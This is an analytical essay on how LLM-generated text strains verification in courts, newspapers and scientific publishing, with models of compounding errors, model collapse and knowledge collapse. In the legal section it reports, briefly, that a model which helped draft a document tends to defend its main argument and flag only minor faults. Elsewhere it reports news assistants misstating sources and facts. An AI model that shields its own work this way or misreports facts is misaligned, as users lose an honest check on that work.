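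Judges have more work to do in pro se cases because they must read the complaint generously, look past technical defects and often explain procedure that a lawyer would already know. A plaintiff who files three more motions pays almost nothing to draft them, while the defendant pays a lawyer to answer each one. Even if the new cases are as good on average as the old ones, the court needs more hours to give each the same attention, as in the screening example, where submissions doubled but their quality stayed the same.

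### What an undetected fabrication would look like

Every entry in Charlotin's database is a fabrication that somebody caught, usually before it could decide a case. In that sense, a long list is evidence that the check works. A court that never caught a fabrication would look better in the statistics, but it could be missing many of them. Judges also act on what they find, whereas publishers had acted on very few of the papers with false references in the *Lancet* audit.

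But the inventions people catch are likely to be the ones that are easy to detect. Legal Reader describes an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were citations to nonexistent cases, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Misrepresentation is probably more common among the errors nobody has caught, because a quick search for the case can't expose it. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit as saying that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. If models stop inventing case names but still misdescribe real cases, the database could shrink without briefs becoming more accurate.

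An LLM may not help its user find such errors either. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that a model that has just helped write a document tends to find minor faults and defend the main argument.

Evidence is even harder to check. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), summarising a Guardian report, says journalists found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In one, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked for the most "tear-jerking" statement it could write. No database can show whether a witness felt what a statement describes. Someone has to ask the witness, and in many cases nobody has a reason to.

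An error is most likely to go undetected when the other side is absent or has no lawyer, the judge is busy, and nobody appeals. The brief would cite real decisions, but one of them would not support the point, and the judge would repeat that point in a short ruling that no research service publishes. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to sample filings at random, including unchallenged ones, and have lawyers read every case the filings cite. Shah and Levy plan to measure hallucinated citations, among other things, in complaints.

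## Journalism: corroboration, fabricated copy and readers' trust

The reporter who receives the tip about a failed safety test decides how far to check it, and her editor decides whether she has done enough. No opposing lawyer reads the story before the public relies on it. If the reporter and editor are wrong, they usually find out from complaints after publication.

### How reporters corroborate a claim

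A second source helps a reporter only if it is independent of the first. Suppose each of two sources is wrong about this kind of claim one time in ten. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong one time in a hundred, but if the second source is repeating what the first posted online, both will be wrong one time in ten. LLMs make it easier to mistake repetition for corroboration, because ten websites can carry the same claim in ten different wordings and look like ten independent sources.

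Corrections are the check on errors after publication. A company wrongly accused of hiding a test will complain and may sue. But an invented quotation in a report on a council meeting may harm nobody, and then nobody has much reason to report it.

Newspapers don't need outside review before they publish a story, so a publisher can drop any step of its own checking. At a small newspaper, one person may write, edit and post a story. A reporter often has hours to check a story, whereas a journal referee has weeks to read a manuscript. Advertisers pay for the readers a story attracts, whether or not anybody checked it. Careful checking earns money mainly through the newspaper's reputation, which takes years to build.

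### AI-written copy in newspapers

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* gives the best estimate of how much LLM text newspapers publish. The researchers, some of whom work for Pangram, ran its detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers put online between June and September 2025. The detector labelled 5.2% of them AI-generated and another 3.9% a mixture of human and AI writing. It flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, so false alarms can't explain much of the total.

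The detector flagged 9.3% of articles at papers with a print circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. It flagged 31% of articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, and 8% of those in English. AI use was most common in weather reports and least common in coverage of war and crime. A weather report that an LLM writes from official data needs little checking, so the 9.1% alone is not evidence of thinning.

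The researchers' own fact-check is more worrying. They reviewed 100 articles that the detector had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human, and found at least one false or invented claim in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and 5 of the human-labelled ones. Typical errors were fabricated quotations, wrong statistics and misdated events. If those rates held for the whole collection, about 4,000 of the AI-generated articles and 8,500 of the human ones would contain such a claim. AI copy would then account for about a third of the faulty articles (leaving out the mixed ones), although it made up only a twentieth of the output.

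This is a rough calculation from small samples. AI-generated articles also come disproportionately from small papers, which may have made more mistakes than large ones before they had LLMs. The comparison doesn't show what those papers would have published without LLMs. In some cases, it might have been a press release or nothing.

Readers could rarely tell when a newspaper had used AI. The researchers looked at 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and only seven disclosed it. They found no public AI policy at 186 of the 200 papers.

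One outlet in the collection, *Argonaut*, was written entirely by AI under the names of invented reporters. The researchers could find no information about any of its staff. They also found AI-generated replies in *Dear Annie*, a widely published advice column, and an AI-generated quotation in a California paper's report on a school grant. A human seems to have written the rest of that report. The person quoted probably supplied the statement, so a reporter who phoned to check would have been told it was genuine.

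National papers used AI more in opinion pieces than in news. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, the detector flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces in the summer of 2025 and 0.7% of other articles. Most of the writers it flagged were occasional contributors such as politicians and executives, while veteran columnists used almost no AI. Nearly all the flagged pieces mixed human and AI text, so the AI's part may have been anything from light editing to whole paragraphs.

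### Lost traffic and the money for reporting

AI-written text can also harm newspapers that never publish it, by drawing away readers whose visits pay for reporting. Huang and colleagues generated fake articles for less than two cents each, so a website that publishes such copy needs very little advertising to make a profit.

In *AI and Epistemic Risk* (Hendrix, 2024), the media researcher John Wihbey describes a start-up that enters a "news desert", a place with hardly any local reporting, and uses an AI system to turn public data into stories. Residents might learn things from such a site that they would not learn otherwise. Wihbey worries that the site would also determine what the town argues about, and that the town's reaction would then become material for the next story. How much advertising AI-written sites take from newspapers is unknown.

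Google now answers many queries with an AI-written summary called an AI Overview, and people who read the summary may not visit the newspaper behind it. According to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*, Google search sent 33% less traffic to more than 2,500 news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that visits from search fell by 60% for small publishers, 47% for medium-sized ones and 22% for large ones over two years. The figures come from Chartbeat, a company that measures web traffic.

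A site that loses 60% of its visits from search loses a much smaller share of its total traffic. Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* put search at about 19% of publishers' traffic in July 2025. A small site that began with that share and lost 60% of it would have lost about 11% of its total visits. For a large site, the loss would have been about 4%. Search's share had been fairly steady until then, so either other traffic was also shrinking or most of the fall in search visits came later.

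It isn't clear how much of the decline AI summaries caused, as Nic Newman of the Reuters Institute says in Briefly's *AI Is Still Hammering News Sites, Google Search and Social Referrals Plunge*. He notes that Google had largely kept AI Overviews away from hard news, and that search traffic to American sites rose for several months after the Overviews appeared. But Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* that Google produced an AI Overview for 61 of the 100 news queries a British think tank tried in October and November 2025. Those queries included sport and celebrities, so both observations may be right.

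*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) offers more direct evidence of cause. It estimates that AI Overviews reduced search engine traffic to Wikipedia. It doesn't estimate whether Wikipedia will have less content as a result, and unlike many newspapers, Wikipedia doesn't depend on advertising.

Some companies have cut jobs as their traffic fell. AdExchanger reports that *Business Insider* lost 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025 and then cut 21% of its staff. Google introduced AI Overviews about two years into that period, so they can't have caused all of the loss. The founder of Stereogum, a music blog that lost 70% of its advertising revenue in a year, blamed AI Overviews most but also blamed Facebook and X for showing fewer links. PPC Land reports that the magazine publisher Condé Nast increased its revenue in 2025 even though the share of its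 visits that came from search had fallen to a quarter. It relied on subscriptions, events and licensing deals, which a small local paper would find harder to sell.

Chatbots replace few of the readers that publishers have lost from search. Search Engine Journal reports that they account for less than 1% of publishers' page views from referrals, even after visits from ChatGPT more than tripled in a year. Blocking AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, doesn't seem to help either. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) compared publishers before and after they blocked the crawlers and found that blocking reduced their traffic. Tobitt adds that, as of January 2026, publishers could not keep their work out of AI Overviews without also becoming less visible in Google search.

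The loss of traffic is well documented, but AI's role in it is uncertain. The figures don't count reporters or hours of checking, so they can't show how much less reporting there is. Local papers were losing advertising to Google and Facebook long before LLMs, and a further loss of 11% of visits would hurt most at papers with only one or two reporters left.

### Errors by AI assistants

AI assistants can also misreport stories that a newsroom checked properly. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested this with the BBC in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and opinion added by the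 assistant.

They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common was sourcing, with the assistant giving no source or one that didn't support what it said in 31% of answers. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20%, and missing context in 14%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30–37% for the other three assistants.

In one French test, Gemini was asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute and quoted a Radio France comedy segment as if it were news. It linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information. Assistants did worst on developing stories, such as the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, and best on simple facts.

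The raters worked for broadcasters whose reporting the assistants reuse and compete with, which might have made them strict. They also asked each assistant to use their own organisation's material, which ordinary users don't do. But a smaller Polish test got very similar results. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports that a press research company put 60 queries to each of three assistants and found significant problems in 46% of the answers, including sourcing problems in 27% and accuracy problems in 19%. Chance alone could move the 46% by about seven points, and the mix of assistants was different, so the close match is partly luck. Problems were less common on general news (33%) than on specialist subjects such as health and gardening (60%).

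Assistants have been improving. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in the first round, published in February 2025, to 37% in the second. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested newer models in February 2026. They had an LLM write 2,100 multiple-choice questions from BBC stories that were in six languages and usually less than a day old, then put the questions to six chatbots with web search. Four of the six, including two versions of Gemini, answered more than 90% correctly. GPT-5 answered 85% correctly.

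A chatbot can sometimes pick the right answer from a list without having found the story. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options from one day's questions, the best systems scored 11–13% lower, at around 80%. They still got roughly one question in five wrong, which is close to the EBU's figure for accuracy, although the two studies asked different kinds of question.

The chatbots did much worse when a question contained a small false detail of the kind a reader might misremember. Models that scored 88–96% on ordinary questions got 19–70% of these right, and the most easily misled model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. An editor who got such a question from a reader would probably notice the mistake when she looked up the story.

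More than 70% of the errors on ordinary questions arose because a chatbot found the wrong page or no useful page. When it found the right one, it nearly always answered correctly. All six chatbots scored lowest in Hindi, where they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Chatbots therefore depend on reporting that is easy to find in the reader's own language, and they may be reducing the income that pays for that reporting. The BBC's stories are unusually easy to find, so questions about a small local paper's stories would probably have produced more errors.

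### Credulity, cynicism and the liar's dividend

Readers who can't tell checked text from unchecked can make two mistakes, which *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) calls credulity, or believing convincing fabrications, and cynicism, or believing nothing, including what is true. If 90 of 100 stories are true, a reader who believes them all ends up with 10 false beliefs, while a reader who believes none misses 90 true stories. Cynicism could therefore do more harm than credulity when most news is accurate.

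Cynicism also helps people who have something to hide. The "liar's dividend" is the benefit a guilty person gets from dismissing a true report as fake. Suppose a voter thinks there is a probability *p* that a politician took a bribe. A credible-looking report would appear with probability *a* if he did and *b* if he didn't. After seeing such a report, she should believe it with probability

*p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*).

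If *p* is 20%, *a* is 90% and *b* is 10%, her belief rises from 20% to 69%. If she comes to think that fabricated reports are common and raises *b* to 30%, the same report raises her belief only to 43%. Her belief that fakes are common helps the politician even if nobody has fabricated anything about him. If a newspaper can persuade her that *b* is still 10% for its own reports, its report will still raise her belief to 69%.

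*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) used five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether politicians benefit from falsely calling true stories fake. Participants learned of real political scandals and then saw a made-up response from the politician. Calling the story fake won back some support when the report was in text, but did little when it was on video. It also helped politicians more than apologising or staying silent. The false denials did not lower people's trust in the media generally. Politicians could already dismiss stories as "fake news" before ChatGPT, and the experiments did not test whether LLMs make the tactic work better.

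Trust in news is low. The Reuters Institute (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its annual *Digital News Report*. According to the University of Oxford, 37% of them trusted the news, the lowest figure since the survey began measuring trust in 2015, and trust fell in 29 of the markets. These figures don't link the fall to AI. People also lose trust for political reasons, or because the news they see has become worse, in which case losing trust would be sensible.

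Commenting on the assistant study, senior EBU official Jean Philip De Tender said that people who don't know what to trust end up trusting nothing, DW reports. The study can't confirm this because it rated the assistants' answers and did not follow the people who read them.

Surveys suggest that some people trust AI more readily than they trust the press. The EBU reports that just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, told the BBC they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. And 42% said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. If people act as they say they would, a newspaper could check a story carefully and still lose readers' trust when an AI assistant garbles it. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, only 4% of chatbot users regularly click through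 to the original source, where they could see who made the mistake.

Disclosing AI use can also reduce readers' trust in a newspaper. The newspaper audit cites several experiments in which readers found the same kind of text less credible when they learned a machine had written it. Editors who disclose AI use may therefore lose readers to those who don't, which could help explain why so few of the flagged articles carried a disclosure.

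In one field experiment, a reliable newspaper benefited from its readers' distrust of news. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, showed some readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. Those readers trusted all news a little less, including this newspaper, but they visited its website slightly more often and were slightly less likely to have cancelled their subscriptions five months later. People who don't already read a respected newspaper might react differently.

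### Whether demand limits the harm

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about generative AI and misinformation are exaggerated. False stories were already plentiful and free before LLMs, they say, but most people saw few of them because readers have limited attention and mostly give it to established outlets. The minority who read a lot of misinformation look for it because they distrust institutions or hold strong partisan views. On this account, a thousand more false articles would mostly compete with the existing ones for the same readers. Better prose wouldn't change much either, since crude fabrications already satisfied these readers. Simon et al. also saw little evidence that tailoring a message to each reader makes it much more persuasive.

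Some evidence since 2023 supports them. In the think-tank study that Tobitt describes, news outlets supplied 40% of the sources behind AI assistants' answers, and government websites another 23%. The assistants cited the BBC and the *Guardian* more than any other outlets, and they did not send users to obscure fake sites in large numbers.

Most people still get their news from sources other than chatbots. The *Digital News Report* found that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% worldwide in a year but did not rise in the United Kingdom or the United States, according to Press Gazette. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) gives a higher figure from the regulator Ofcom, but the two surveys may count different kinds of use.

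Research on persuasion gives more reason for concern. Suzgun and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which conversations with AI systems shifted people's political attitudes, and the methods that made the systems more persuasive also made them less accurate. A chatbot that answers objections differs from the targeted messages Simon and colleagues had in mind. But the participants had agreed to the conversations, so the experiments don't test whether people would give a misleading chatbot their attention in ordinary life.

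Disinformation experts are more worried than Simon and colleagues. In *The Verification Crisis*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 21 of them to rate threats from 1 to 7, and AI-generated text averaged 6.1, just below faked video. The sample was small, the researchers recruited it partly through personal contacts, and the survey measured opinions about harm rather than harm itself.

The argument from demand is convincing about websites full of fabricated stories, because hardly anybody has to read them. It is much less reassuring about errors in the sources people use for ordinary news. Someone who opens the local paper to find out what the council decided, or asks an assistant how many people died in an earthquake, isn't looking for misinformation but may get it anyway. The argument also doesn't address news outlets' loss of income, which can leave no reporter to cover a council meeting.

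How much harm these errors do depends on how many people read and believe them, which is what the available data cover least. The newspaper audit counted articles, not readers, so an invented quotation in a story that forty people opened counts the same as one in a story that forty thousand opened.

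## How losses could accumulate, and when they could turn sudden

Most of the errors that researchers have found in papers, court filings and news stories are small, and institutions have always tolerated some errors. If new errors only add up, the damage should level off at a predictable point. If they also make later errors more likely, the damage could speed up, and an institution that had been weakening for years might fail suddenly. Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe is also more plausible if small harms reinforce one another.

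### Whether errors compound

In a hypothetical scientific field, 10% of the 100,000 existing papers are unreliable. The number of papers grows by 5% a year, 20% of the new ones are unreliable, and nobody corrects anything. After ten years, the field has about 162,900 papers, of which about 22,600 (13.9%) are unreliable.

If *s* is the unreliable share at the start, *q* the share among new papers and *g* the yearly growth, the share after *t* years is

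*q* − (*q* − *s*) / (1 + *g*)^*t*.

This figure rises towards 20% but never passes it, reaching 16.2% after 20 years and 17.7% after 30. The damage stays in proportion to the fall in quality, and the old papers dilute it for decades. But someone who relies mostly on new work, such as a newspaper reader, faces the 20% straight away, whereas someone writing a systematic review draws on much more of the record.

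Correction slows the decline. If researchers find and correct a fraction *c* of the unreliable papers still in the record each year, the unreliable share settles at *q* × *g* / (*g* + *c*). If they correct 2% a year, the share reaches 12.1% after ten years and levels off at 14.3%. If they correct 5%, it stays at 10%. Publishers' slow response to the false references found in the *Lancet* audit suggests that real correction rates may be low.

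So far the unreliable share of new papers has been fixed at 20%. But referees judge a new paper partly by comparing it with earlier ones, so a less reliable record could make them worse at checking. If this effect is mild, the unreliable share of the record still settles, but at a higher level. For example, if every extra ten percentage points of unreliability in the record add five points among new papers, the share settles at 30% instead of 20%.

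A sharper effect creates a threshold. Suppose referees cope until 15% of the record is unreliable, after which half of all new papers are unreliable. Without correction, the unreliable share passes 15% in year 15, reaches 29% by year 25 and keeps rising toward 50%. If researchers correct 2% a year, it levels off just below the threshold.

It also takes more correction to bring the record back below the threshold than to keep it there. In this example, a correction rate of about 1.7% a year is enough to keep the record below the threshold, but bringing it back after it has crossed takes about 11.7%. Engineers and ecologists call this hysteresis, meaning that reversing the change that caused the damage is not enough to repair it.

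The 15% and 50% figures are invented, and whether real referees have such a breaking point is an open question. Past damage could lead to more in at least three ways.

### Text that returns as training data

Authors copy false references from one another, and LLMs learn from text that earlier LLMs wrote. Since 2023, researchers have used the term "model collapse" for what can happen when LLMs are trained this way over many rounds. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) summarises the best-known study, by Shumailov and colleagues (2024), as showing that models trained repeatedly on their own output degenerate and gradually lose the unusual cases in the original data. Each new model inherits the errors of the one before and adds some of its own.

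*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that collapse depends on discarding the old data. It analyses a chain of simple linear models, each trained on data from earlier ones. If new data replace the old, the squared error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If each model learns from all the data so far, including the original real data, the error stays below a fixed limit.

The error has a limit because each round of artificial data is a smaller share of the accumulated data. The *i*-th round adds an error proportional to 1/*i*², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this result to other kinds of model. A developer who drops the real data but generates more artificial data each time gets an intermediate result, in which the error grows slowly but without limit.

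*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is less reassuring. It finds that a model trained on a mixture of real and artificial data performs worse than one trained on real data alone unless the artificial share shrinks towards zero, and that the loss can be greater for larger models. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* counts only errors that grow without limit, whereas *Strong Model Collapse* counts a lasting loss of performance. *Position* (2025) adds that when data accumulate, the share of real data can fall towards zero without the error growing indefinitely. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) again proves that collapse follows if artificial data replace real data completely, but finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the result.

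AI developers can keep old text, and new text on the web mostly adds to the old rather than replacing it. A limited loss therefore seems more likely than a runaway one, as in the example's mild-feedback case rather than its threshold case. But these results are about how faithfully a model reproduces its data, not whether the data are true. If 50 papers cite a false finding, a model that reproduces the literature perfectly will repeat the finding.

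People's beliefs can go through a similar loop, because an AI system learns from what people write and people then learn from the system. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues model this loop mathematically and find that if the system updates faster than a certain threshold, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn. Systems trained on local or topic-specific data improve learning in every environment they model. Replacing those systems with a single global one worsens learning on at least one subject.

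### Experts who stop learning

An expert who lets an AI system handle the hard cases may lose the skill to check its work, and her profession may lose what she would have discovered by working on them. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, presents an economic model of this process with a threshold.

The model assumes that a good decision needs both general knowledge, which a whole community shares, and knowledge of the particular case. A physician, for example, has to understand both the disease and her patient's symptoms. Each kind makes the other more valuable. When she works through a difficult case, she learns about her patient and also adds a little to what her profession knows. She has no reason to count the second benefit, since it goes almost entirely to other people.

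Now she gets an AI agent that gives good advice about each patient. Her own effort gains her less, so she makes less of it. Her decisions today are at least as good as before, but her profession learns less. Its members need general knowledge to understand particular cases, so when the profession knows less, they have less reason to study their cases, and effort falls again.

In the model, general knowledge collapses only if people cut their effort sharply when AI advice improves (economists call such effort elastic) and the advice is accurate enough. A community can then end up with either plenty of general knowledge or none, depending on how much it starts with. Better AI widens the range of starting points that lead to none, and beyond a certain accuracy they all do. According to the MIT Stone Center's summary of the model, the personal advice is then of little use too, because people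 no longer understand enough to apply it.

In an invented example, a profession's general knowledge starts at 100 points. Ten percent goes out of date each year, and members working at full effort add 10 points, so the level holds. If AI cuts their effort to 60%, they add 6 points a year and the level falls towards 60. But if studying a case is no longer worthwhile below 70 points, members stop when the level passes that threshold in year 14, and the profession then loses a tenth of its remaining knowledge every year. If AI systems themselves added 2 points a year to the members' 6, the level would settle at 80 and never reach the threshold.

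Kallel and El Louadi make this last possibility one of their main objections. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins, has added to biologists' shared knowledge, and an assistant can help a physician turn a difficult case into a published report. They say the model sets the machine's contribution to zero, which is true of the basic version. Acemoglu and colleagues relax that assumption in an extension and find that the same forces operate as long as machine-made data are an imperfect substitute for human learning, though a collapsed community then keeps some knowledge. The dispute is over how large the machine's contribution is.

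The other gap, which is harder to fill, is that the model doesn't measure how much people cut their effort, even though its results depend on this. Kallel and El Louadi expect physicians and lawyers to go on learning because of licences, liability and professional pride. If they are right, peer review is more exposed than law, since referees are not licensed or tested and most are unpaid. But hundreds of lawyers have filed citations they hadn't checked, despite being licensed.

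In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that generations never overlap in the model. Each period has one group of identical people, who choose their effort once. She argues that adding older people, the grandmothers of her title, would change the model's stability results. Her point applies directly to journals and courts, where senior editors and judges work alongside their juniors for decades. They can pass on what they know, but juniors who never practise judgment can't acquire it from them. Catalini and colleagues' "Missing Junior Loop" concerns such juniors.

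The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi report that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. The programmers who stopped asking still have problems, but they now solve them in private, where nobody else can learn from the answers. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite a study that found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects for which ChatGPT is a good substitute.

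But some of that reasoning may have moved to company wikis and other places that researchers can't see. People may also spend the time they save on harder problems and publish what they learn. A Stack Overflow question also doesn't check anybody's claim, so the decline is only indirect evidence about referees, law clerks and fact-checkers.

History also gives some reason for doubt. Kallel and El Louadi point out that Socrates, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, warned that writing would make people forgetful, and that printing and the internet caused similar fears. They think this record should make us more sceptical of any new alarm. But they don't think it justifies dismissing the alarm about AI, because earlier tools stored or spread the results of reasoning, while AI agents can do the reasoning.

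The model also implies an unusual policy of temporarily halting AI agents while people rebuild general knowledge, then permanently capping the agents' accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi point out that no developer has a reason to make its product worse, and a cap would be very hard to enforce internationally. They prefer the other policy the model supports, better pooling of what people learn, which always helps in the model.

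### Falling back on reputation

Checkers who run out of time may judge the author instead of the work. This can be sensible for each editor and still do harm overall. Suppose a journal receives 200 manuscripts from well-known authors, of which 60% are sound, and 200 from unknown authors, of which 30% are sound, and its referees can read only 200. If the editor sends out only the manuscripts from well-known authors, her referees will see 120 sound papers. If she picks at random, they will see about 90. Relying on reputation is the better policy for her, but her referees never read the 60 sound papers by unknown authors.

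Editors have some basis for doing this, since Zhao and colleagues found more false references in papers by less experienced authors. On Freelancer.com, employers put more weight on reputation after application letters became less informative. No one has measured whether editors, judges or news editors have done the same because of LLMs.

This kind of damage would consist of sound work that never appeared. It would not show up as errors, because the papers the journal did publish would be at least as reliable as before. The damage could also build up, because journals recruit their referees from people who have published. If 5% of a field's established authors retired each year and no newcomers replaced them, half would be gone in about 14 years. Real journals would still accept some newcomers, so the decline would be slower.

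An established name also becomes worth more to people who want to publish weak work, and paper mills already sell authorships. If editors check famous authors less, some of those authors will probably check their own work less too. Reputation would then stop being a good guide to quality unless someone kept checking it against the work.

### Hartzog and Silbey's "death sentence"

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors at Boston University, give a much bleaker account in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", including law, universities and the press. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms and practices of a field, not a particular court or newspaper.

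Hartzog and Silbey describe three kinds of harm. First, staff who hand work to an AI system lose their skills, and the know-how that employees used to pass on to their successors is lost too. Second, decisions become hard to question because the rules behind them are hidden inside the system. Hartzog and Silbey imagine a taxpayer who gets a $100,000 bill from a tax office that can't explain how its software arrived at the figure. Third, people become isolated because they deal with an agreeable machine instead of colleagues who might disagree.

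These harms come mostly from using AI inside an institution, whereas the argument about AI-generated text begins with what arrives from outside. The two are connected through the institution's ability to adapt. In the earlier example, a field avoids the threshold by correcting more of its errors, which requires people who notice that something is wrong and are willing to say so. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI removes such people from the decision and that institutions then become rigid. If they are right, institutions would be losing the ability to adapt at the same time as their need for it grew.

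Their essay supports this with theory and examples, but it does not measure whether any institution has become less able to change. *Organization Science*, for one, doubled its number of senior editors when submissions rose. They also argue that AI does harm whether it is right or wrong, because staff lose skills when it is right and someone has to repair the damage when it is wrong. That shows there is harm in both cases, but not that the harm exceeds the benefit. For journalism, they rely partly on Kate Crawford's warning that AI will train on its own output until it produces nonsense, which the research on accumulating data gives good reason to doubt.

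Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, argues that critics of AI's effects on institutions implicitly compare AI with institutions as they ought to work. He makes this point in the abstract of his response, which appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* Real courts and universities have serious faults, and AI might ease some of them. For a person who can't pay a lawyer, the alternative to imperfect AI help is often no help at all. The growing number of settlements in cases without lawyers gives this argument some support.

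Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both pieces for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, thinks Perlman's question partly misses the point, because the essay is about the social side of institutions, not their output. But he thinks AI is speeding up a decline that had already begun. His example is from 2020, when reporters at the *New York Times* objected to how the opinion section was run and the publisher gave in, although the news and opinion departments were supposed to be separate.

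In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, Marcus strongly supports the essay but thinks its title should say "generative AI", because the criticism applies to current systems and not to every possible kind. The essay goes well beyond its evidence when it forecasts that institutions will die, but it is more convincing as a reason to watch whether they can still correct themselves.

### Singh's account of collapsing validation

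Singh (2025), in *Epistemic Destabilization*, proposes ways to measure a collapse of checking. He describes three processes that reinforce one another: people produce more claims than anyone can check, AI-written text returns as input for more text, and tired checkers turn to surface features such as format, fluency and citation counts. The last of these he expresses as a ratio,

*F* = *L* / (*A* × *Q*),

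where *L* is the load of machine-made or recycled material, *A* the attention available to checkers and *Q* how finely they can tell good work from bad. He expects surface judgments to take over once *F* passes a level that differs between fields.

Singh lists four signs to look for and says that the absence of any one would count against the theory, but he analyses no data himself. Findings from science give a rough idea of how the theory might fare, though none come from the tests he specifies.

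| Sign of collapse | Possible measure | What studies of science have found |
|---|---|---|
| Output grows faster than checking capacity | Submissions compared with editors' and referees' time | *Organization Science* expanded its editorial team in step with submissions; computer science papers are growing much faster than before |
| Texts become less varied | Variety of words; overlap between separate collections | No significant change in the trend for word variety in five fields |
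| Checkers fall back on surface features | Shorter reviews, more disagreement, more decisions without review | Unclear |
| References and stock phrases lose contact with real sources | Audits of whether references exist | False references rose steeply from mid-2024 |

The variety of words has stayed steady, which by Singh's own rule already counts against the theory in science. He also tracks decisions made without outside review, but an increase could mean either that editors are exhausted or that they are rejecting weak papers efficiently. And he compares how fast output and capacity are growing, whereas Ma's condition compares their levels. If a journal can check 1,000 manuscripts a year and receives 400, submissions can grow faster than capacity for years before they exceed it.

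### Telling thinning, a threshold and adaptation apart

A rising number of known errors can't by itself show which of these is happening, because people may have started looking harder. The most useful measure would be the share of newly accepted items that experts find unsound when they check a random sample the same way every year. Submitting test manuscripts with deliberate errors would measure the false acceptance rate directly.

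| | Ordinary adaptation | Thinning | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound share of new items | Rises, then falls back although submissions stay high | Rises roughly in line with the load on checkers | Jumps without a matching jump in load |
| Checking per item | Recovers, or a better method replaces it | Falls while the formal steps stay the same | Falls sharply as checkers give up or leave |
| If submissions return to their old level | Little further change | Quality recovers | Quality stays low |

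The bottom row is the strongest test, since a bad year can look like a threshold if it coincides with the release of a new LLM. A conference that caps the number of papers per author would provide a natural experiment. If the quality of its checking recovers within a year or two, the overload itself was causing the damage. If it doesn't, the overload has had a lasting effect, though a slow recovery could also mean that new referees need time to learn.

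Thinning is hard to detect early because the changes are small. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would have to check about 200 papers from each of two years to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the share of unsound papers from 10% to 20%. To detect a rise from 10% to 12%, they would have to check about 3,800 from each year. At five hours a paper, checking each year's papers would take about 1,000 hours of expert work for the larger rise and 19,000 for the smaller one. A slow decline could go on for years before anyone could prove it.

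They should also sample new items rather than the whole record. In the threshold example, the unsound share of new papers jumps from 20% to 50% in one year, but the unsound share of the whole record rises only from 15% to 17% in the following year.

The existing data don't point to a threshold. *Organization Science* seems to have adapted, though with drawbacks. False references look more like thinning, since they became more common where authors used LLMs more. Repeating random audits of accepted papers, unchallenged filings and ordinary news stories over several years would be a much better test.

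### Losses that are hard to reverse

A publisher can delete a false reference in minutes, and AI developers can go back to archives of text from before ChatGPT. A false finding takes longer to remove because other papers have built on it, and authors keep citing papers after journals retract them.

Lost skill takes even longer to restore. If a field stopped training referees today, few people would notice at first, because experienced referees would carry on. Once they retired, the field would need years to train replacements and might have few people left to teach them. Waiting therefore does the most harm where the people who can check work are close to retirement and few younger ones have practice.

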